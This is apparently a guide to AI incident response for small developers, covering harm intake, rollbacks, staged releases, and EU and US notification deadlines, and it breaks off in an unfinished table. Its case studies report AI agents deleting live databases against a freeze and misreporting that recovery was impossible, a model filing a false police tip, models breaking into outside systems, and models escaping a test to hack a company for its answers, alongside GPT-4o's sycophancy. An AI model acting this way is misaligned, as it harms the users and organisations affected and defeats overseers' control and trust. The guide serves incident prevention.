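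California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for small firms. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it might apply to a sleep assistant that remembers users and chats with them every night. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many such referrals they made in the previous calendar year, so they need to count them from the start of 2026. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law mostly governs the conversation itself, so a firm could comply without giving a worried parent a way to report harm.

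The US Take It Down Act depends on reports from the people affected. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. An image generator with a public gallery would probably fall under the act, while a text-only sleep assistant would not. The 48 hours include weekends, so if a request arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until Monday, the firm has already missed the deadline.

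Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to offer a way to report it, respond promptly to reports and publish contact details. For a three-person firm, these app store rules may be the most pressing, because a store can remove an app much faster than a court can hear a case. Google's wording is too narrow for safety reports. Someone who received a dangerous sleep plan may not think of it as offensive, so a reporting form should also include the option "Someone was hurt or could be".

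### Sixty messages in one day

On an ordinary Tuesday, the sleep company receives 60 messages by email, through its app and in app-store reviews. Fifty-seven are about payments, logins, suggestions and similar matters, and the other three mention possible harm.

At 9 a.m., a man asks for a refund on his mother's subscription. He writes that she followed the assistant's five-hour sleep plan and "clipped a parked van" on the way to work. She is bruised but otherwise fine. The support worker records a harm report and phones the engineer on duty, rather than just issuing the refund and closing the ticket. The mother's injury alone would be level 2 on the company's severity scale, but the report is level 1 because other users on the same sleep plan will be driving the next morning. The worker also asks the son whether his mother had told the assistant that she drives.

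The second message is a one-star review posted at lunchtime. The user had told the assistant they would be happier not waking up, and it had wished them sweet dreams and played the sound of rain. This is also level 1, because the user may be in danger now. The store shows only a nickname, so the team can't phone the user. The support worker replies publicly with a crisis line, while an engineer searches the logs for the phrase, finds the user code and sets the app to show the crisis line when the user next opens it.

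Late in the afternoon, a lawyer writes that a client spent two nights in hospital after taking sleeping tablets with alcohol on the assistant's advice. The incident lead treats the report as level 1 and immediately stops the deletion of the client's conversations. The relevant one is 26 days old, and the company would have deleted it in four days. In it, the assistant warned the client against combining the two.

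The lead still needs to know whether other users received worse advice. An engineer asks the same question 20 times and gets the correct warning each time. Since 20 attempts can miss a rare fault, the engineer also searches the past month's logs for conversations about alcohol and finds no bad advice. The lead writes down why the company is ending the safety investigation, signs the note, and leaves the legal claim to the company's lawyer.

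A keyword filter would have found only one of the three reports. A filter for "suicide", "overdose", "die", "kill", "hurt" and "hospital" would flag the lawyer's letter, but also a complaint that the app is killing a phone's battery, another that the screen hurts the user's eyes, and praise for an ocean recording that is "to die for". It would miss the review and the son's report about the van. Adding "crash" would not catch the son's report, because he wrote "clipped", but it would flag every report that the app had crashed.

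A language model would probably recognise all three and could move them to the top of the queue. A person should still read the rest. Reading 60 messages a day at two minutes each takes two hours, which the company can manage. Reading 2,000 would take about 67 hours. At that volume, the company could read every message the model flags, plus a random 100 of the others to estimate how many harm reports the model misses.

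A level 1 report needs attention within 30 minutes even at 11 p.m., when the support desk is closed, so reports that users mark "Someone was hurt or could be" should go straight to the phone of the engineer on duty. Some people will choose that option to get a faster refund, but ten such calls a week, at five minutes each, would take less than an hour. App-store reviews can't trigger a call unless the company builds an alert for them, so until then someone should check them every morning, including at weekends.

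## Stopping the harm by rolling back, restricting or withdrawing a model

After the son's message about the van, the sleep company's engineer has 30 minutes to start work. Explaining why the assistant put a driver on a five-hour sleep plan will probably take much longer. Containment is any step that stops harm from continuing before anyone knows the cause. In this case, the engineer should switch off sleep plans and leave the rest of the assistant running. A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version of its model, instructions, data or tools. It would not help because the assistant has offered such plans since its launch.

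A rollback suits harm that starts soon after a change. Speed matters because an AI product produces answers much faster than staff can read them. Microsoft points out in its advice on responding to AI incidents that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one.

### What a rollback restores

An AI product has at least five parts that its developer can change separately, so restoring one leaves the others unchanged.

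| Part | What the old copy brings back | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Behaviour the model learned in training | New instructions or documents may still produce the bad answer |
| System instructions | The standing text that sets the assistant's role and limits | A retrained model may follow the old text differently |
| Filters | The old rules for blocking questions and answers | They may miss wording that only the new model uses |
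| Retrieval data | The documents the assistant looks up before it answers | A search index may still hold the bad document |
| Tool permissions | The old limits on what the assistant may read, change or send | Actions it has already taken remain in effect |

Suppose Thursday's update to the sleep assistant combined retrained weights, longer instructions and a new leaflet on sleeping tablets, and the leaflet gives twice the correct dose. On Saturday a user reports the dose. The engineer suspects the weights because retraining was the biggest change, and restores Wednesday's weights. The assistant still looks up the leaflet, so it keeps recommending the double dose.

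Deleting the leaflet fixes new conversations but not open ones, because a chat model rereads the conversation before each reply and may repeat its earlier mistake. If the assistant also keeps notes about each user, the notes may include "takes two tablets".

The engineer often can't tell which part is at fault. Microsoft notes that bad behaviour can come from training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own context acting together, so an investigation may never isolate a single defect. It is therefore safer to restore all five parts from the same release:

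1. Save the reported conversation and a copy of the current version.
2. Switch off answers about medicines while the work continues.
3. Load all five parts of Wednesday's release on a test copy.
4. Ask the harmful question at least 20 times, in several wordings.
5. Move users to the restored version, and close conversations that contain the bad answer.
6. Repeat the test on the live product before allowing answers about medicines again.

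A complete rollback undoes good changes along with bad ones. If Thursday's update fixed a flaw that let users read each other's conversations, restoring Wednesday's version brings the flaw back. The version list should mark security fixes so that the engineer can reapply them. User data also needs separate treatment, because restoring Wednesday's database would erase everything users have entered since.

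Replit, a start-up founded in 2016, has an AI agent that builds software for its users. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint saves the code, files, connected databases and conversation with the agent together. Neon, which supplies the database technology, explains that rolling back also restores the agent's context from that point, so its behaviour matches the restored code. Before rolling back, users can try the old version on a separate copy of the data.

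### Switches, pinned versions and shutdown

A developer can also restrict a product without changing its version. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, disabling features, restricting permitted uses and, as a last resort, shutting the model down. Blocking users works against deliberate misuse but does little about bad advice, which can reach anyone.

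A feature switch is a setting that turns off one function without a new release. It takes effect within seconds, and users keep everything else. But the developer has to build the switch before the incident, and a topic of conversation is harder to switch off than a separate feature. If 2% of the sleep assistant's conversations concern medicines, that is 2,400 a day, and a filter that recognises 95% of them would still miss 120. Sleep plans are easier to disable if a separate part of the software creates them.

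Pinning a version means asking for one named version of a model instead of whichever is newest. The developer's tests remain valid because the model doesn't change unexpectedly. However, a pinned product also doesn't get the upstream provider's fixes, so somebody has to read the provider's notices and test each new version, or old faults will remain.

Full shutdown is the most reliable choice when nobody knows how far a fault extends, but it can also cause harm. Patients who depend on the medicine company's assistant for reminders could miss a dose while it is off, so the company should be able to turn off the chat and keep the reminders. Someone also needs the authority to make the decision. A small firm can grant it in three written sentences, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that large developers' safety frameworks often leave unclear who has the final say on a pause.

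### Staged release and rare harms

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad update can reach, and it works very well for common faults. If an update spoils one conversation in 50, a trial with 5% of the sleep company's users would produce 120 bad conversations on the first day.

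When a harm is rare and takes days to discover, faster discovery can prevent more harm than a faster rollback. Suppose an update to the sleep assistant harms one person in every 20,000 conversations. At 120,000 conversations a day, that is six people a day. If the company releases the update to everyone, discovers the fault after 72 hours and takes four hours to reverse it, about 19 people are harmed, 18 before the discovery and one during the rollback. Halving the time to discovery would prevent nine harms on average, compared with 0.5 for halving the rollback time.

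Now suppose the company first releases the update to 5% of users for 72 hours. Those users have 18,000 conversations, and the expected number of harms falls to 0.9. But there is about a 41% chance that no harm occurs, because each conversation has a 19,999 in 20,000 chance of being harmless, and that raised to the power of 18,000 is 0.41. In that case the company sees no problem in the trial and releases the update to everyone, and it then harms about six people a day.

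The staged release is still worthwhile. If the company stops when it notices any harm in the trial, and otherwise needs another 76 hours to find and reverse the fault, the expected total is about nine harms instead of 19. That figure assumes that harmed users report what happened. If only one in three does, the chance that the company hears of no harm during the trial rises to 74%, and the expected total rises to about 15.

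A longer or larger trial detects more, but it also harms more people.

| Share of users | Length of trial | Expected harms in the trial | Chance that no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 days | 0.9 | 41% |
| 5% | 10 days | 3 | 5% |
| 20% | 3 days | 3.6 | 3% |
| 50% | 1 day | 3 | 5% |

Whatever its share and duration, a trial must be large enough that the company expects three harms if it is to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A trial with no observed harm is therefore good evidence that the model has no common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones.

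The company can do better by looking for bad answers instead of injuries. Suppose only one bad answer in 20 hurts anyone, because most users ignore it or know better. The trial would then contain about 18 bad answers. A filter that catches half of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 27 flags, nine of them correct, and one person could read them all in an hour.

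Testing before release harms nobody. The company could run 60,000 simulated conversations, half a day's normal traffic, and have a second model mark the answers for a person to check. But the simulated users may not resemble the real ones. If the fault appears only when someone mentions a rare medicine, and no simulated user mentions it, the test would miss the fault however many conversations it included.

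Releasing updates in stages also delays improvements. When an update repairs a dangerous fault, holding it back from 95% of users leaves them exposed, so urgent repairs should get a shorter test and reach everyone within hours of it.

### How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update

A trial can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

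OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release and rollback that took about five days. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

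Changing the instructions first was a good decision that a small developer can copy. The rollback was still necessary because the fault came from the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and restoring old weights does not erase that memory.

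OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. In its account, the company does not name the person who made the decision. A larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the update, since people tend to enjoy flattery.

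Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even when the metrics looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). This is only one decision, but it fits the promise, and ordinary users didn't need a rollback because the model was never released to them.

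A small company can often reverse an update faster than OpenAI did, because it has fewer servers to change. But it has a harder time noticing the problem, because it has fewer users. A company with 400 users might need months to notice a change in tone that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, saw in a weekend.

### When an agent has already acted

A rollback changes what a system will do next, but it doesn't reverse actions the system has already taken, such as making a payment or sending an email. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

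Two design faults made the deletion possible. The agent worked on the same database that served the live app, and nothing in the software enforced the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation. The recovery then nearly failed because the agent told Lemkin, when he asked, that restoring the data was impossible. In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, he reported that the rollback had worked. Users need recovery instructions written by people, because an agent that has just caused an incident is a poor source of advice on repairing it.

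Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable on 20 July and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr praised the speed of these changes, which Masad announced within 72 hours, but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

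Separating the test and live databases addresses the main cause. Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the test database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, carry over to the live one. An agent's mistake could still destroy live data if the user publishes without checking.

In a similar case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Cursor's maker was founded in 2022, and the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request to Railway, the cloud host, removed both the data and the backups stored with it, as PocketOS's founder describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*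 (Crane). The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. Railway says its system accepted the request as it would any other authorised command. The company waited 48 hours before erasing data that customers deleted through its website, but it did not delay deletions requested by software. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April and extended the delay to software requests.

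Returning Cursor to an earlier version would not have restored the lost reservations. Crane's company, PocketOS, depended on a copy that Railway held, and other customers may not be able to rely on one. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a database, wrote that Railway had credited the PocketOS recovery to off-site disaster backups. A reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. A small firm should keep a backup with a different company, under a password that its agents cannot access.

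NIST, NSA and CISA have since advised developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A powerful access token stored on a laptop is a misconfiguration that an agent can easily find. For an agent that handles invoices, the developer could hold every payment to a new supplier for a day and require a person to approve payments above a certain sum. Both measures slow the product down for customers who bought it to save time, so they are best kept for actions that nobody can reverse.

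If an AI agent has already acted wrongly, staff should stop it, cancel its passwords and use its logs to list every action it took. They then have to deal with each action separately, by phoning a bank, correcting a record or writing to whoever received a false message.

### Rented models and published weights

The medicine company, which rents its model, can roll back only to versions its upstream provider still offers. Suppose it pins a version that the provider will retire on 30 June, and moves to the replacement on 28 June. On 8 July a relative reports a doubled dose. The old version is no longer available, and the company's old instructions may not work properly with the new one. If the company had moved on 1 June, it would have had four weeks to change back.

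Moving early to a new model version helps only with faults that appear before the old one is retired. The company also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the retired version, such as another provider's model that it has already tested, or a set of answers written by a pharmacist. A second model takes work to maintain because the company has to test each change to the instructions on both models. For a nine-person firm, the pharmacist's answers are probably the better choice. A firm that fine-tunes a rented model has more to lose, since its own version usually becomes unavailable when the provider retires the base model.

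The sleep company does not have this problem, because it stores its own copy of an open-weight model and nobody can retire it. For the same reason, the publisher has few options for stopping harm. The usual containment tools barely work on copies that have already been downloaded, according to Tech Policy Press.

A publisher can ask people for an email address before they download a model, then use it to send them a warning and a corrected version. This won't reach anyone who got the model from somebody else. It is safer to offer the model for several weeks through a service the publisher controls before releasing the weights, because the publisher can still fix any faults found during that time for everybody. The wait delays outside researchers and customers who want to run the model privately, and rare harms may still go unnoticed.

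### Corrections and recalls of medical devices

Medical device law has a formal procedure for this. In the United States, a recall can be a removal, where the manufacturer takes the product back, or a correction, where it repairs or relabels the product on site. A software update that fixes a dangerous fault can therefore be a recall even if no one returns the product. FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. The examples assume that the sleep company sells its assistant as a treatment for insomnia.

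| Class | Danger to health | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious injury or death | The assistant recommends a lethal dose |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | A faulty sleep diary leads users to take needless tablets that make them ill for a day |
| III | Unlikely to cause harm | The app displays the wrong version number |

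A medical device manufacturer usually starts a recall itself, though the FDA can order one. The manufacturer has to keep records of its corrections and removals, and report those made to reduce a risk to health. It also has to check that customers received the warning and acted on it. An ordinary software firm may consider its work done once it has released an update, whether or not customers have installed it.

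A firm has to know where a product is to recall it. Most medical devices carry a code that identifies the model and often the batch. FDA can order manufacturers of some higher-risk devices, such as certain long-term implants, to track each unit to the patient. The manufacturer must then be able to supply the patient's details within ten working days of a request.

A developer that hosts its own product could trace users more easily than that, but only if it keeps the right records. The sleep company deletes user codes after 30 days, so it couldn't tell who had used a faulty version two months ago. For a year, it could keep a separate list of which versions each account used, without any text from the conversations. The list would still be personal data, but a thief would learn far less from it than from the logs.

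Recall data show that problems with AI medical devices often appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that FDA had cleared and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that took the same main route to market. By the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

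The findings on company type are about whether a company is publicly traded, not its size or age. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjusting for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no reported validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones.

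Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the team had expected public companies to manage risk better. The paper suggests that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch products too soon, but does not test this. Public companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

The type of product could also explain part of the difference. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for product type. If public companies make more of the scanners and monitors while start-ups mostly sell software, the start-ups would have fewer recalls even if they were no more careful. Lee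 and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so a firm that fixed a dangerous fault in a routine update would appear to have had no problem.

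## Notifying authorities, partners and affected people on time

After the sleep company stops its assistant from giving out new sleep plans, it still has to warn people who already have a five-hour plan and will drive to work tomorrow. It may also have to tell a regulator, a business customer or its insurer. A notification clock is the time a rule or contract allows between learning of an incident and reporting it. Common clocks run from 24 hours to 60 days, and they don't all start at the same moment.

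### From the event to the notice

A notice can be late because the company was slow to detect the event, slow to decide that it was reportable, or slow to send the notice after deciding.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

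Detection therefore took 72 days, while the decision and the notice together took nine. The police called the delay unacceptable. If Anthropic had phoned them on the day it found the tip, they would still have heard 72 days late. The delay did little damage because the police system had marked the tip as spam and no homicide investigator received it. Hoefer (2026) uses the episode to argue that incident reporting involves at least three clocks, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

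Anthropic gave notice faster in an earlier case, though detection was again slow. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incident happened in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on Monday. It therefore took at least 12 weeks to detect the earliest incident, and three more days to give notice. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A published security address would have made that organisation easier to find.

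Most laws count the reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors nothing can take months to discover a leak and still report it on time. Under some rules, the deadline starts even later. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident matters to investors. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in making that determination, but this is harder to enforce than a fixed deadline.

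A small firm can limit the second interval by giving the incident lead a fixed time, such as two hours, to answer four questions:

- Did anyone see personal data they should not have seen?
- Did someone exploit a weakness in the product?
- Was anyone seriously hurt, or could they be if it happened again?
- Does a contract or insurance policy require notice?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the lead should check the company's table of deadlines. The lead should also record the times of the event, its detection, the decision and the notice. Without those four times, the company cannot tell a regulator when its notification deadline began to run, or see afterwards which interval it needs to shorten.

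### What the statutes count as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues quote the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident": an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses.

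California's SB 53 uses the much narrower term "critical safety incident". It covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of such a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The act reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

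New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers replaced it with California's definition in 2026.

The same event can meet one of these definitions but not another. The father whom the medicine company's assistant told to double his blood thinner has suffered serious harm to his health, which would meet the European definition if the assistant is a high-risk system. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, even if the world's largest developer had made the assistant, because one person in hospital is not a catastrophe and nobody lost control of a model. The false murder tip would probably meet neither definition. It seems to fit the federal agencies' voluntary category of a control incident, which includes unauthorised communication with outsiders and covers breaches of implicit as well as written limits.

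### Current deadlines

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Days are calendar days unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover a small AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes, if its system is high-risk; in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
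| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Only if it provides such a model and has signed the code |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; a final report later | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, if it sells software or connected products |
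| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only if it trained a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new AI oversight office | Only if it trained a frontier model |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Data protection authority and affected people | Yes |
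| US state breach laws | Exposure of listed types of personal data | Varies; 30 days in California | Affected residents and sometimes the state | Usually |
| US Health Breach Notification Rule | Breach of health records held by an app outside hospital privacy law | 60 days | Users and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, if it keeps such records |
| US device reporting | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | FDA | Yes, if its product is a medical device |
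| EU device reporting | Serious incident with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | Yes, if its product is a medical device |

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026. This is the act's general start date, still given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and it covers Article 73 because that article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which has been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay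 includes almost all of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption will last longer for a stable product than for a start-up's assistant that changes every week. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) proposed a reporting form that developers can practise with before the duty to report takes effect.

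The sleep company's assistant would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act while it offers only relaxation and general advice. If the company sold it in Europe as a treatment for insomnia, the reporting rules for medical devices would already apply. From August 2028, the AI Act would mainly add a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, because Article 73 leaves other medical device incidents to those rules.

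Article 73 also affects how engineers contain a fault. During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This is another reason to save a copy of the faulty version before restoring an old one.

The duties for general-purpose models are already in force. The law firm Cooley notes that the 2026 changes did not alter them, and that the EU AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have to report serious incidents, and the act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice sets specific deadlines for this general duty, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Smaller firms can comply with the code in simpler ways, but the incident deadlines are the same for everyone who signs.

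For most small developers, the Cyber Resilience Act matters more. Its main rules start in December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 (legal text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). A phone app counts as a product under the act, along with the servers it needs to work. A service that customers use only through a website may fall outside it. Regulators can't fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour warning, but they can for missing the 72-hour notice.

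The 72-hour limit for reporting personal data breaches could change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours, requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, and creating a single online entry point for several kinds of incident report. A firm should check which rules are in force when it writes its plan.

### Which laws reach a small developer

Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a developer depends on how much computing it used to train a model, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. If the sleep company fine-tuned a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, it used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is less than a two-millionth of the threshold. A firm that rents its model uses no computing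 for training.

The California law's duty to report critical safety incidents covers any developer that trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the law as applying to AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but that threshold is for publishing risk assessments and for the act's fines. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore have to report an incident, although it would not face those fines.

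Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act's reliance on computing power because it is a poor indicator of what an AI agent can do with its tools. They also point out that the developer of an open-weight model often can't observe incidents in other people's copies, and argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain. The sleep company, for example, can see dangerous answers that the publisher of its original model cannot, yet neither New York nor California requires it to report them. Whether such firms should have their own duty to report is a question about minimum requirements.

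General laws still apply to small firms. Merken and Scarcella report that all 50 US states have data breach laws, though the types of data covered and the deadlines differ. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about safety, for instance by hiding a known weakness. The largest gap in reporting duties is for harmful advice from a product that is neither a medical device nor, in Europe, a high-risk system. If the sleep assistant persuades a driver to sleep five hours a night and the driver crashes, the company may have no legal duty to tell any authority.

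The company should still tell its users. Suppose its logs show that 3,100 people received a five-hour plan in the past 30 days. An engineer can send them an in-app message the same evening: "Stop following the plan. Don't drive if you feel sleepy. Talk to a doctor before you restrict your sleep again." The logs no longer identify people who received a plan earlier, so the message should also appear to everyone who opens the app. The message can go out before the lead knows why the assistant gave the advice.

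### Voluntary disclosure

No general US law requires a developer to publish dangerous behaviour it discovers in testing if nobody has been hurt. In September 2026, OpenAI set itself targets for publishing such cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer and have no stated limit. Any employee can flag a case and, if their request for disclosure is overruled, take it to senior leaders.

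The targets apply only after somebody has noticed a problem and classified it. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with the new procedure had happened the previous October, about 11 months before. The slowest track is also meant for complex cases involving third parties, who have the most urgent need to know. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal duties can delay the details. A small firm that copies the scheme should also commit to phoning people on the day it learns that it has harmed or exposed them, however long the public account takes.

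The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. According to Hoefer, the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for laboratories to report incidents. Congress had not passed a general reporting duty, so "must" overstated what the law required.

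Notifying the government is one of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month. Their document creates channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The invoice agent's payment, which the bank's transfer limit stopped, would probably count as a near miss under the document's definition. The agencies would learn little from one such report, but with 30 from different firms they could see that agents often find the same gap in payment software.

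Developers do not have to publish everything they tell the authorities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of affected organisations, partly at their request, and gives less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Before publishing it, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. A small firm should also notify authorities and affected organisations before publishing, so that nobody learns from a news story that an AI agent accessed their systems.

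### When the developer is the victim

A small AI company may also be harmed by another developer's incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI said the models reached limited private data, according to Fried and Sabin's summary.

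A victim in this position has to begin its response without knowing who is responsible. Its own notification deadlines also run from when it learns of the breach, even if the company whose agents caused it says nothing for weeks. If the sleep company found an unknown agent reading its users' conversations, it would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, whether or not the agent's developer had explained what happened.

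The developer that caused the intrusion usually holds the best evidence, because it has a record of each command its agent sent. A useful notice to the victim would give the start and end times, the accounts and addresses the agent used, the files it opened, any passwords it obtained, and whether copies still exist. With these details, the victim might find the affected records in an hour instead of a week.

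The developer may not know who all the victims are. In one incident that Anthropic found, a model uploaded malicious software to a public software repository, and a security company that downloaded it had passwords stolen. No contact list prepared in advance would have included that company. In such a case, the developer has to ask the repository's operator to remove the file and warn everyone who downloaded it.

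OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Without that review, the two victims Anthropic managed to reach might still not know they were affected.

### One leak and three deadlines

Suppose the sleep company is based in Dublin and also supplies its app to a hotel chain for night staff. The contract requires the company to notify the chain within 24 hours of suspecting a security incident. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, a stranger discovers that changing a digit in a request reveals other users' conversations, and begins downloading them.

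| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
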